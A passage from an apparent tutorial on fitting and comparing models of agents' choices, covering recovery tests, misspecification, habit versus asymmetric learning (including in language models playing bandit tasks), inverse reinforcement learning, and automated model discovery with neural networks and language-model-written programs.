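To test the measure of depth variability, Kim and colleagues simulated choices from each person's fitted router and then fitted a new router to those choices. They repeated this with routers that used the person's average probabilities in every situation, so the true variability was zero. The routers fitted to these choices still had a median variability of 0.25 nats, compared with 0.43 for the original routers. More than half of the measured variability can therefore arise even when planning depth doesn't depend on the situation.

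A likely reason is that mutual information can't be negative, so chance errors can't average out to zero. Suppose an agent uses deep planning half the time everywhere. In ten visits to each of two places, it might by chance do so six times in one and four in the other, which looks like a weak dependence on place. Many more such patterns are available to the router in the road task, because each situation there consists of 113 numbers.

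The study found that people with more anxiety had lower depth variability, with a correlation of −0.30. In the simulations with no true variability, the recovered measure still correlated with anxiety at −0.24. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, differences in people's average use of each depth could produce the correlation alone. The finding is therefore poor evidence that anxious people adapt their planning less to the situation.

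The method recovered depth shift much better than depth variability. Depth shift is the difference between a person's average planning depth near a vehicle and away from one. Ranking people by the recovered shift gave almost the same order as ranking them by the true shift, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.59 for depth variability. When the true shift was zero, the median size of the recovered shift was 0.18, compared with 0.73 for the original routers. But this test covered only the router, because the four policies stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues also note that a person who simply chose more randomly near vehicles could appear to change planning depth there.

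An analyst who wants to claim that a trained agent plans further ahead in some situations than in others should also simulate agents that always plan equally far ahead, and report how large a difference the method finds in them.

### The choice of fitting method

Parameter estimates depend on the method used to search for the best parameters, as well as on the model and the data. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fitting the same models to ten data sets from people and animals playing bandit tasks. One was the Nelder–Mead method, a standard search that many psychologists use, and the other used neural networks and the optimisation techniques for training them. The two methods predicted choices about equally well but gave different parameter estimates.

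Many parameter values can fit an agent's behaviour almost equally well, as they do for a slot-machine player that never makes a mistake. Predictive accuracy then can't show which estimates are better, but tests on simulated agents can, because the analyst knows the agents' true parameter values. Xiong and colleagues found that the deep learning method recovered those values more accurately when data were scarce. Its estimates were also more consistent when the same individual repeated a task.

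*Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* (2025) also found large differences in consistency between fitting methods. The parameters of its best model had good to excellent reliability across two sessions when the researchers used expectation-maximisation, but poor reliability when they used maximum likelihood. In this kind of study, expectation-maximisation usually estimates how a parameter varies across the group and uses that to steady each individual's estimate. A method can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that gave every agent the same value in both sessions would be perfectly consistent, so a comparison like this also needs a recovery test.

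A search can also fail to find the best fit. *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free approaches to fitting and comparing models* (2025) mentions poor starting points and likelihoods with several peaks among the causes of failed recovery. Wilson and Collins show such a likelihood for a model with only two parameters, where the search stops at different peaks depending on where it starts. They recommend starting from many random points and keeping the best result, adding more starting points until the result stops improving.

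With simulated data, an analyst can tell whether poor estimates come from a failed search or from uninformative data by comparing the likelihood at the true parameters with the likelihood at the estimated ones. If the true parameters fit better, the search missed them and needs improving. If the estimates fit as well or better but are far from the truth, the search worked, and the analyst needs more data or a different experiment.

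### What passing a recovery test shows

If an analysis passes these tests, it will probably give the right answer for an agent that works like one of the candidates, has parameters in the tested range and does the same experiment. This is a useful result, and many analyses fall short of it. But the simulated agents satisfy the model's assumptions because the analyst built them that way, so the tests provide no evidence that a real agent does.

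Successful recovery doesn't show that a model's assumptions hold for real data, though researchers sometimes claim it does. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) models how travellers learn from experience. Its recovery test went well, even for learning rates, which are generally hard to recover from short sequences of choices. The paper reasonably treats this as evidence that the model is identifiable and the software works. It also treats it as evidence that the model's psychological assumptions hold for real data, but the test used simulated travellers and would have gone just as well if real ones chose their routes in a completely different way. Wilson and Collins describe successful recovery as a best-case scenario, because the process behind real behaviour is probably more complex than any of the candidate models.

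Poschl's simulations show what can happen when the true model is not a candidate. They included a simple value learner that works differently from all three candidate models. Model 1 had the lowest AIC on the learner's data, at 223.0. A model that guessed at random among the four available actions would have scored 223.8 with the same penalty, so Model 1 predicted the learner's choices hardly better than chance, which an analyst who looked only at how the candidates ranked would have missed.

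## When the true model is missing from the candidates

Model comparison can rank only the models an analyst supplies. If none of them produced the data (misspecification), one still ranks first, and more data usually makes its lead look more decisive. Wilson and Collins call this "the elephant in the room" of model comparison. Misspecification is normal with a trained network, because a rule with a few parameters will almost never match exactly how the network chooses.

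### A decisive win for a false model

Suppose the colour-or-shape agent blends the two features. It picks the red ball over the blue cube on 90% of congruent trials, and the red cube over the blue ball on 70% of conflict trials. In the logistic model used earlier for this agent, these rates correspond to weights of about 1.5 for colour and 0.7 for shape.

The analyst considers only two models, "colour only" and "shape only", and assumes that either kind of agent would follow its feature 90% of the time. In 100 conflict trials, the agent picks the cube 70 times and the ball 30 times. Each choice again changes the odds by a factor of 9. The agent picks the cube 40 more times than the ball, so the final odds in favour of "colour only" are $9^{40}$, or about $10^{38}$ to 1. After 1,000 trials with the same proportions, they would be about $10^{382}$ to 1.

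Yet "colour only" predicted 90 cubes, with a standard deviation of 3, and the agent picked 70, more than six standard deviations too few. A model that tosses a coin on every trial would have predicted these choices better than "colour only", by about 1,300 to 1. The enormous odds in favour of "colour only" show only that "shape only" is even worse. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates, so if they are all wrong, the least bad one can end up with nearly all of it.

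With enough data, the comparison selects the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the agent. When every candidate is false, the winner can depend on the mix of trials in the experiment. If the analyst added the coin toss to the list, it would win when more than about 84% of the trials were conflicts, and "colour only" would win otherwise. A candidate that matched the agent exactly would win or tie with any mix, so a winner that changes with the mix, even with plenty of data, is a sign that the true model is missing from the list.

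### When noise hides the error

The mismatch was easy to see because the analyst had fixed the noise level in advance. If the analyst instead fits the noise level of "colour only" to the conflict trials alone, the model follows colour 70% of the time and matches the data perfectly. It will also predict further conflict trials as well as any model could, so holding back some of these trials to test it, though a good defence against overfitting, would not expose the error.

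Holding back a different kind of trial from the fit would show that the colour-only model is wrong. An agent that uses only colour and departs from it 30% of the time should pick the red ball on about 70 of 100 congruent trials. The real agent picks it on 90, which is 4.4 standard deviations more. If the analyst fits both kinds of trial together, the model predicts 80% for each, which is 2.5 standard deviations too low for the congruent trials and 2.5 too high for the others.

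In this case, the analyst can conclude without a list of models that shape affects the agent's choices, though not how. Every trial offers one red object and one blue one, so an agent that ignored shape could not tell the two kinds of trial apart and would choose red equally often in both. With such an agent, a gap as large as 90 against 70 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments.

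To find out how, the analyst needs more candidates. Adding a blending model improves the log-likelihood by 6.5 nats over "colour only" with adjustable noise, and the Bayesian information criterion requires only 2.6 for the extra parameter. But if the analyst had thought of switching instead of blending, they would have selected a false model that passes every check so far. An agent that follows colour in 75% of episodes and shape in the rest, each with 90% reliability, also picks the red cube on 70% of conflict trials and the red ball on 90% of congruent ones. The switching model would fail only in an experiment that could separate switching from blending, such as one with several conflict trials in each episode.

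### Letting the fitted model play the game

When an agent learns during the experiment, a model predicts each choice partly from the agent's earlier ones, so even a poor model can predict well. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, compare this to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. The forecast is often right, but it explains nothing about the weather and could not generate a realistic year of it.

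One simulation illustrates the problem. A learner chose between two symbols, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 15 trials the payoffs swapped, and the learner gradually changed its preference. Two simple models were then fitted to its choices. The win-stay-lose-switch model tends to repeat a choice that paid out and change after one that didn't. The repetition model tends to repeat the last choice whatever happened. The repetition model had the higher likelihood, although it takes no account of rewards. The learner seldom changed its choice from one trial to the next, so predicting a repeat was usually right. Each prediction was based on the learner's actual previous choices, so after a switch the model's predictions were soon right again.

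The remedy is to run each fitted model through the task from the beginning, so that its choices depend on its own earlier choices instead of the agent's. When run this way, the win-stay-lose-switch model favoured the better symbol and reacted to the swap, but the repetition model did neither. An analyst should therefore reject the repetition model as an account of how the agent learns, despite its better fit. Wilson and Collins also warn that the surviving model's poor fit probably means a better model exists.

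Palminteri and colleagues also show that the conclusion depends on which aspect of behaviour the analyst checks. Their data came from an agent with random noise in its learned values, which made its successive choices depend on one another more than a standard value learner's do. They compared the standard learner with a model that bases each choice on a weighted average of recent choices. Only the standard learner reproduced the change of preference after the swap, but the other model again had the higher likelihood. An analyst who checked only behaviour after the swap would therefore have accepted the standard learner, which lacks the noise.

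They advise deciding in advance which behavioural effect matters, and including at least one candidate that can produce it and one that can't. If a model's simulations fail to produce the effect, that is lasting evidence against the model, whereas success shows only that the model hasn't been ruled out so far. They surveyed studies of learning and decision-making from major journals, and up to 82% of those with computational models reported no such simulations.

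### An agent that cannot see the picture

Wilson and Collins describe a case in which the false model gives the agent information it doesn't have. On each trial, one of three pictures appears and the agent presses one of three buttons. One button is correct for two of the pictures, another is correct for the remaining picture, and the last is never correct. A "blind" agent doesn't see the pictures and learns a single value for each button. A "state-based" agent learns a separate value for each combination of picture and button.

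Both agents end up correct about two-thirds of the time. The blind agent can do no better than press the button that works for two pictures out of three. The state-based agent could do better, but its choices are noisy. When Wilson and Collins fitted the state-based model to both, it predicted the blind agent's choices better than the state-based agent's.

This happens because the blind agent is more predictable. A rough calculation using geometric means shows how large the effect can be. If the state-based agent presses the correct button two-thirds of the time and divides its errors equally between the other two, even a perfect model of it gives its choices an average probability of only 0.42. Suppose the blind agent always presses the same button, and a false model gives that button a probability of 1 for two of the pictures and one-third for the third. The false model then gives the agent's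 choices an average probability of 0.69. A model can therefore have a high likelihood just because the agent is consistent.

Simulation exposed the mistake. With the parameters fitted to the blind agent, the state-based model learned the task much better than the blind agent had, whereas the usual warning sign is a model that performs worse than the agent. With the parameters fitted to the state-based agent, the model's learning curve was much like that agent's own. Separating the agents' errors by picture should also reveal the difference, because the blind agent is almost always right about two pictures and wrong about the third, while the state-based agent makes errors with all three.

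### Mechanisms left out of every candidate

Sometimes the candidates are wrong because they all omit something the analyst considers unimportant. In the side-bias example from Wilson and Collins, leaving out a learner's preference for the left machine distorted the parameter estimates. In a badly balanced experiment, the same omission could also make an agent seem to use a feature that it ignores. If the red object was on the left in 70% of conflict trials, an agent that always went left would appear to follow colour in 70% of them. The analyst can prevent this by putting each object on each side equally often and adding a side preference to every candidate.

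A tendency to repeat earlier choices is harder to deal with, because it can look like a difference in how an agent learns from good and bad results. Suppose a learner values both options at 0.5, has a consistency $\beta$ of 4 and learns from both wins (worth 1) and losses (worth 0) at a rate of 0.3. A win raises the value of the chosen option by 0.15 and the log odds of choosing it again by 0.6, and a loss lowers them by the same amounts. If the learner also has a habit that adds 0.4 to the log odds of any choice it has just made, the log odds change by +1.0 after a win and −0.2 after a loss, so it repeats its choice 73% of the time after a win and 45% after a loss.

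A model with separate learning rates for wins and losses, but no habit, can match both percentages. With the same $\beta$, the rates must be 0.5 for wins and 0.1 for losses. The analyst would conclude that the agent learns five times as fast from wins as from losses, although it learns equally fast from both.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this error in full simulations. They also found the reverse error: learners with different rates and no habit appeared to have a habit if the model allowed only one rate. They therefore recommend a hybrid model with both mechanisms, in which

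$$\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \beta\,(Q_A - Q_B) + \varphi\,(C_A - C_B).$$

$C$ is the choice kernel's record of recent choices, and $\varphi$ is the strength of the habit. The two learning rates affect only $Q$.

Psychologists had reported that people learn more from results that confirm their choices. Sugawara and Katahira tested 143 people and found the same asymmetry when they used a model without a habit, but not when they used the hybrid model, which included one. Some of the asymmetry remained if the hybrid model's habit depended only on the most recent choice, so modelling a nuisance mechanism too simply can leave part of the error in place. They also reanalysed two older data sets, and most of the asymmetry disappeared in one. In the other, people learned more from bad results than from good ones, and this difference remained.

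*Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), the reply from researchers who had reported the asymmetry, applied a hybrid model to nine experiments with 363 people. The asymmetry shrank but remained significant in most of the experiments.

Fitting even a hybrid model can produce a false asymmetry, as Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) showed in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*. They simulated agents with a habit and equal learning rates, then fitted the hybrid model, which included the true model as a special case. On average, the estimated learning rate was still higher for confirming results. In one common design, this error disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, while most of these studies use 200 to 400. The error was larger when the fitting method assumed in advance that habits are weak, as it did in many earlier studies.

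They estimate the size of the false effect and test whether the real data show a larger one. They fit a model with a habit and equal learning rates to each participant, simulate about 1,000 new data sets from it, and fit the hybrid model to those. This shows how much asymmetry the analysis would report if the learning rates were equal. Five of ten published experiments showed significantly more asymmetry than that, or four when the difference was scaled by the overall speed of learning. Together, the ten experiments still supported a real asymmetry in people.

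### Do language models learn more from good news?

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar asymmetry in Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic language model. Claude played slot machines in four imaginary casinos, with its earlier choices and winnings listed in the prompt. Over 50 runs of 96 choices, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse ones. A model with two learning rates beat a model with one, with an average probability of 0.93.

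Neither model included a habit of repeating choices. The comparison therefore shows that Claude was more likely to repeat a choice after a loss than equal learning rates would predict, but not why. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process might explain the pattern.

Two further experiments seem to support their interpretation, but a habit of repeating one's own choices could produce both results. In one, the prompt also gave the result of the machine Claude had not chosen, and the asymmetry reversed for that machine, as it would for someone who favours evidence that they chose well. Sugawara and Katahira found the same reversal in simulated learners with equal learning rates and such a habit. In the other, the prompt attributed some plays to another person, and Claude appeared to learn equally from that person's wins and losses. The habit would not apply to those plays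 because somebody else made the choices.

Schubert and colleagues also trained transformer networks on these tasks, found the same patterns, and argued that asymmetric updating may be rational. Networks trained this way approach the best possible strategy. Yet ideal updating of a machine's estimated payout rate is symmetric, at least in the basic task. If all payout rates are equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ plays the best estimate moves $1/(n+3)$ of the way towards the next result, whether that is a win or a loss. This fraction falls from a third on the first play to a twelfth on the tenth.

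The fitted models had fixed learning rates, so they couldn't represent this decline. An agent with well-established estimates will often stay with a machine after a loss, and fitting a fixed-rate model to that behaviour may produce a low learning rate for losses. Vidal-Perez and colleagues say that declining learning rates might also be mistaken for asymmetry. The fitted asymmetry may therefore be weak evidence about how these networks update their beliefs.

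A language model's history is text, so an analyst can test for a habit directly by writing that history. Suppose a prompt lists 50 visits on which the model always played machine B, and both machines would have paid out every time. If both machines' values start at 0.5, even a learning rate of 0.1 would bring them to within 0.003 of each other. A learner with asymmetric rates and no habit would then have almost no reason to prefer B, but a learner with a habit would keep choosing it.

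Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose another experiment that does not rely on fitted learning rates. An agent first learns about two pairs of options, one with a high average payoff and one with a low average payoff. In each pair, one option's payoffs vary a lot and the other's vary little. The agent then chooses between the two options in each pair. If it learns more from confirming results, it should prefer the variable option in the high pair, because it overweights that option's best payoffs. In the low pair, which it mostly rejected while learning, it should prefer the steady option. In their simulations, agents with a habit and equal learning rates had no preference in either pair. An agent that simply likes risk would prefer the variable option in both.

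More recent language models also seem to repeat their choices often. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 two options that each paid out 25% of the time. At the most deterministic setting, the models switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. Wang and colleagues fitted a value-learning model with no habit term and concluded that the language models learn slowly and choose very consistently. The fitted values of $\beta$ were almost exactly 5, the highest value allowed in the fit.

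A simple calculation suggests that the fitted learner cannot reproduce this behaviour. If each payout counts as 1, an option that pays out 25% of the time settles at a value of about 0.25, while an untried option stays at zero. With $\beta$ at 5, the log odds of staying are about 1.25, so the learner would switch on about 22% of trials. The fitted $\beta$ has probably risen to its limit because nothing else in the model can produce so much repetition. Wang and colleagues initially rule out the limit as the cause, but later say that adding a habit to the model could show whether the high $\beta$ is real or comes from misspecification.

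### Inferring rewards with the wrong decision rule

When an analyst infers an agent's goals from its choices, the assumed decision rule can be wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a very mild error in this rule can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. The size of the resulting error depends on which assumption is wrong.

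*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that assuming an agent always chooses perfectly is the most fragile option, because the inference is unreliable if the agent follows any other decision rule. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 95% of the time and the worse one 5% of the time. An analyst who believes that the agent never makes mistakes must conclude that it finds the two actions equally good.

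The softmax rule is much more robust to wrong assumptions. If an analyst assumes the wrong $\beta$, the inferred rewards have the wrong scale but still rank every policy correctly, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). If the analyst only needs to know which policies are best, assuming softmax also works for agents that follow many other decision rules, provided they take every action sometimes and the best action most often. An agent would fail this condition if habit made a worse action its most likely choice.

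Under any of the standard decision rules, an analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about how actions change the environment, can misjudge what the agent values. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a reward of 1 now and a prize 20 steps away. If its discount factor is 0.9, the prize must be worth $1/0.9^{20}$, or about 8.2. An analyst who assumes 0.95 will infer a value of about 2.8. If the agent must then choose between a reward of 4 now and the same prize one step away, the analyst will expect it to prefer the 4, but it will prefer the prize, which is worth about 7.4 to it after discounting.

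These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't imply that every slightly wrong assumption leads to a large error. The analyst can check a particular case by repeating the inference with several plausible discount factors and decision rules. If the conclusion changes, it depends on an assumption that the choices have not confirmed.

### Recovery tests with agents outside the candidate set

The recovery tests that produce a confusion matrix use only agents simulated from the candidate models. To find out how the method performs under misspecification, the analyst should also simulate agents that no candidate describes.

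1. State the conclusion that the analysis might reach, such as "the agent uses only colour".
2. Write some models for which the conclusion is false and others for which it is true. Give both kinds mechanisms that the candidates lack, such as a habit, a side preference or a declining learning rate.
3. Fit these models to the real agent's choices and simulate new choices from the fitted versions, so that the simulated agents resemble the real one.
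4. Run the whole analysis on the simulated choices, including every check on the winning model.
5. Report how often the analysis reaches the conclusion when it is false, and how often it fails to reach it when it is true.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues used a version of this test, with one rival mechanism, for learning rates. The table below applies it to the blending agent from the start of this section. The candidates are again "colour only" and "shape only", and the analyst concludes that the agent uses only colour if the "colour only" model wins the comparison and passes the check.

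| Noise level | Trials | Check on the winner | Wrongly concludes "colour only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 100 conflict | Number of red choices is within two standard deviations of the prediction | under 1% |
| Adjustable | 100 conflict | Same | over 99% |
| Adjustable | 100 conflict, 100 congruent | Red choices are equally common in both kinds of trial, at the 5% level | about 5% |
| Adjustable | 20 conflict, 20 congruent | Same | about 64% |

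The comparison picks "colour only" at least 95% of the time in every row, so the analyst must rely almost entirely on the check to detect the error. With adjustable noise and only conflict trials, the check can't detect it, because the model always matches the number of red choices. With 20 trials of each kind, a suitable check is available but usually misses the error. An analyst who ran this test before the experiment would know to include congruent trials and to collect many more than 20 of each kind.

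The test can include only mechanisms somebody has thought of, but the simulated agents don't have to be simple. Simulating a complicated agent is often much easier than fitting one. For example, an analyst could train neural networks on images in which every object has the same outline, so that they have no information about shape, and then run the analysis on their choices. These networks would probably have quirks that nobody designed, but the analyst would know that they don't use shape. If the analysis classified some of them as using shape, the analyst would have found a flaw without having to guess its cause. Analysts can also use computer searches to generate new candidate models, which makes them less dependent on what they happen to imagine.

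## Using neural networks and program search to propose candidates

Researchers increasingly use computers to propose candidate models. They train neural networks to predict an agent's choices, or ask language models to write candidates as programs. These searches cover far more possibilities than a person could list, but each is biased towards some explanations over others. This bias matters most when several explanations fit the behaviour equally well, because it then determines which one the researchers find.

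### Limiting what a network can remember

A recurrent neural network carries numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice and reward. An analyst can train such a network to predict an agent's choices without specifying a learning rule, and the numbers then act as latent variables. But an ordinary network tends to mix several quantities in each number, which makes the numbers hard to interpret.

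Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, discourage this by making information costly. Their network has five latent variables, each with its own small network for updating it. Every variable, and every input to an update, passes through a bottleneck that multiplies the signal $z$ by $m$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Training adjusts $m$ and $\sigma$ along with everything else to minimise

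$$-\sum_t \log p(c_t \mid h_t) \;+\; \kappa \sum_t \sum_b \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_b^2 z_{b,t}^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_b^2\right),$$

where $b$ runs over the bottlenecks and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. A bottleneck with $m = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ costs nothing and passes only noise, so it is closed. A signal of 1 that passes with $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ costs about 2.3. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, this adds 0.023 to the total on every trial, and the network will keep the signal that clear only if doing so improves its predictions by at least as much.

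The method worked well on simulated agents. One, a value learner like the slot-machine player, made 500,000 choices. After training, only two of the five variables still carried information, and they closely followed the learner's values for the left and right options. Each variable changed only after the agent chose the corresponding option, as in the true rule. Another agent kept an average of recent rewards and used it to adjust a separate preference for left or right. The network recovered both variables and the average's influence on the preference.

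These successes depended on $\kappa$. Miller and colleagues tried nine values and found that strong penalties gave overly simple models that fitted poorly, while weak ones gave overly complex models that fitted well. The right structure was the simplest one that still fitted well. Choosing a model this way assumes minimality, which was true of the simulated agents but may be false of a trained network. The penalty applies on every trial, so collecting more data doesn't weaken it, whereas the Bayesian information criterion's penalty for an extra parameter soon becomes negligible with more data.

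The penalty can also determine which model is selected when several behave identically. Instead of storing its two values, a learner could store their sum and difference and make the same choices. Updating either number after a choice would then require the other number, the choice and the reward, for a total of six inputs, compared with four for a learner that stores the values separately. The penalty favours the version with four inputs, so the method would probably find separate values even in an agent that stored the sum and difference.

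With real animals, the true mechanism is unknown, so it can't guide the choice of $\kappa$. For one rat in a two-option reward task, the strongest of three penalties gave a model with a single variable, which mixed reward-seeking with a tendency to repeat choices. A weaker penalty separated the two tendencies, and the weakest added a slow third variable that altered how the others changed. Miller and colleagues say that the models are not guaranteed to match the true mechanism, and they suggest treating them as hypotheses for further experiments.

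### Networks with one to four units

A simpler way to get a readable network is to make it very small. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar) fitted networks with one to four units to the choices of individual animals. These networks outperformed more than 30 standard models and their variants at predicting the choices. On simulated agents, the network that predicted best had the same number of variables as the agent.

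A one-unit network can be interpreted by plotting how much each outcome changes the log odds of choosing option A against the current log odds. Suppose an agent knows that one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, but not which is which. A win on A raises its log odds that A is the better option by ln 4, or about 1.39. A loss on A lowers them by the same amount, as does a win on B. A simple value learner treats a loss on A and a win on B differently. If it keeps losing on both options, both values fall towards zero and it becomes indifferent. The plot for a monkey looked more like the value learner's.

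Li and colleagues also trained a larger recurrent network to earn rewards in the two-step task. Earlier work had concluded that such agents plan with a model of the task, but the plot of this agent's behaviour resembled that of an agent that infers which place is currently good. Such an agent is much like the "latent-state" agent that Akam and colleagues had shown could be mistaken for one that plans. The match wasn't exact, because the same outcome at the same log odds could change the trained agent's preference by different amounts, depending on what had happened earlier. A single variable therefore did not fully describe the trained agent's behaviour.

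Fitting a neural network to behaviour can reveal patterns that nobody had proposed. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded option moved towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. With this rule added, a standard model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

The number of units is harder to interpret. It estimates how many variables an observer needs to predict the agent, which may be fewer than the agent stores. For example, an observer would need only one variable, for even or odd, to predict the earlier agent that counts red lights in cycles of four. Too little data can also make a small network look best, because larger ones then fit poorly. The tiny networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials to outperform the standard models.

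People usually do fewer trials, so Li and colleagues first trained a large network on many participants and then trained a small one to copy its predictions for each person. In a test on one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. But each individual's model then depends partly on how the others behaved. An analyst studying an artificial agent can often avoid this by running more trials.

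### Replacing one part of a model at a time

A hybrid model keeps the overall structure of a hand-written model but uses neural networks to learn some of its equations. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used hybrids to find out which assumption of a standard learning model was wrong. Their 862 participants chose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The researchers trained each model on some participants and tested it on others.

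| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written learner | Fixed equations for values and for repeating choices | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Same inputs, but networks learn the equations | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

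The comparison between the top two rows is the most informative. RL-ANN could learn almost any rule for updating an option's value from its old value and the latest reward, yet it predicted no better than the hand-written equation. This is strong evidence against all models that use only those two inputs, including ones nobody has written down. A better equation for the same inputs would not have helped, because the model lacked information it needed.

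Memory-ANN's success is weaker evidence for its own design. It keeps reward and choice histories in separate modules and adds their outputs, and the values of unchosen options decay exponentially. A network without these constraints predicted equally well, so the data are compatible with them but don't require them. Eckstein and colleagues also point out that Memory-ANN calculates a new value without using the old one, but this follows from the design, which gives the reward module no access to old values.

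The researchers also ran a model recovery test, which generally succeeded because the less flexible models couldn't reproduce the behaviour of the more flexible ones. However, they fitted one model to everybody, so a flexible network might predict better partly by recognising what kind of person is choosing. Their further analyses suggest that this doesn't explain the main results, though it may contribute to them.

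### Programs written by language models

Programs are easier to read than neural networks, and language models can write many of them. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues, 2026) describes GeCCo, a 2025 system in which a language model writes candidate models as Python functions and revises them based on how well they predict choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that GeCCo's programs matched or outperformed the best hand-written models.

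In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) automated the experiments as well. They used their system to study which of two coin-flip sequences people find more random. The system starts with four "seed" models based on published theories and then repeats the following steps.

1. From the second round on, a language model proposes at least one new theory and writes it as a program.
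2. It suggests 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and the system keeps about 32 with high expected information gain.
3. The system puts the experiment online, recruits 40 people and fits every program to all the choices so far.
4. A language model acting as critic proposes eight statistics on which the best program might differ from the data. The system simulates choices from the program to check them.
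5. Another language model writes new programs to correct any significant differences. The system repeats the criticism and revision once, then keeps the best program for the next round.

To test the system, Prystawski and colleagues removed one of the seed models and used it to simulate the participants. They also simulated "alien" participants with implausible rules, such as judging a sequence more random if it had more heads or longer runs. In both cases, the system found programs that matched the simulated participants more closely than any remaining seed model did. The match seemed closer for the aliens, perhaps because their rules were simpler. The system was much less reliable without the steps where it criticises and revises its programs.

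These tests scored a program by how closely its choice probabilities matched the true ones, over all pairs of sequences with up to eight flips. A perfect match would show which differences between sequences affect the agent's choices, but not how the agent reaches those choices.

In the experiments with people, Prystawski and colleagues ran the whole process three times from the same seed models. One run produced a model in which people compare each sequence of coin flips with a mental prototype of randomness. Another produced two models in which people accumulate evidence from each flip or streak, and give that evidence less weight the further the sequence is from a prototype. The remaining run produced a model in which people use Bayesian inference to judge whether a fair coin generated the sequence, with a penalty for sequences that are too evenly balanced. The root-mean-square difference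 between any two of these four winning models was at most 0.092, or about 9 percentage points in the probability of a choice. A program that matched a simulated agent's choice probabilities this closely could therefore still have the wrong mechanism.

The four models are similar but not behaviourally equivalent. If two models differ by 9 percentage points and one is exactly right, about 180 choices are enough to favour it by 20 to 1. When the researchers combined roughly 11,000 choices from all three runs, the prototype model outperformed the Bayesian one by 102 nats, with a standard error of 17. The runs therefore disagreed partly because each had limited data and the search happened to try different programs. Combining the data helped to choose among these four models, but it couldn't rule out programs behaviourally equivalent to the best one.

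The system's instructions also restrict what it can find. They forbid programs that mix cues from several mechanisms, because early versions produced flexible mixtures that expressed no particular theory. A language model that followed this rule strictly could never propose that an agent blends colour and shape. Applying the rule also requires judging what counts as one mechanism, since the winning prototype model combines the proportion of heads with how often the sequence alternates. The system also penalises long programs, but the penalty of 0.05 nats per line of code is tiny compared with the differences in fit between the winners and the seed models.

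Most of the discovered models were modest revisions of the seeds. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have been too conservative or that the seeds may already have been partly right. Repeating the process with different seeds and another language model would help distinguish these explanations.

### An observer trained on many agents

Another approach is to train one network to interpret many different agents. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built an observer network that uses an agent's behaviour in several grid worlds to predict what it will do in a new one. One part of the observer summarises the agent's past episodes, another summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. The researchers did not give the observer a list of possible goals or decision rules, so its assumptions about a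 new agent come from the agents it was trained on.

Their simplest experiment shows how much this matters. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, which the researchers drew from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ produces agents that nearly always take the same action, and a large one produces agents that act more randomly. If an ideal observer sees an agent take an action $n$ times in $n$ observations, it should give that action a probability of

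$$\frac{n + \alpha}{n + 5\alpha}$$

on the next occasion. After one move to the left, this is 96% for an observer used to agents with $\alpha = 0.01$, but only 25% for one used to agents with $\alpha = 3$. The trained networks closely approximated this rule, and they predicted new agents best when those agents came from the population they had trained on.

The observer can still find distinctions that its designers did not anticipate. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on agents that were themselves neural networks, and used an information penalty to simplify its summaries. It separated agents that could see but had no memory into two groups, and the researchers then discovered that one group explored by following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

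In another experiment, the agents differed in how much of the grid they could see. The observer easily distinguished blind agents from those that saw a 3-by-3 area, but it hardly separated agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 views. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that the past behaviour of these agents differed too little, or that telling them apart did little to improve predictions. Blind agents couldn't show which object they preferred, so the observer's estimate of their preference stayed at its default.

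The observer also learned that agents can act on outdated information. When objects swapped places out of an agent's sight, the observer correctly predicted that the agent would keep heading for the old location. But to make the observer predict beliefs explicitly, the researchers had to train the agents to report where they thought each object was, then train the observer on those reports. An outsider who sees only actions would not have those reports. The reports also had no effect on what the agents did, so predicting them correctly doesn't show that the agents acted on the beliefs they reported.

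### Accurate predictions from the wrong information

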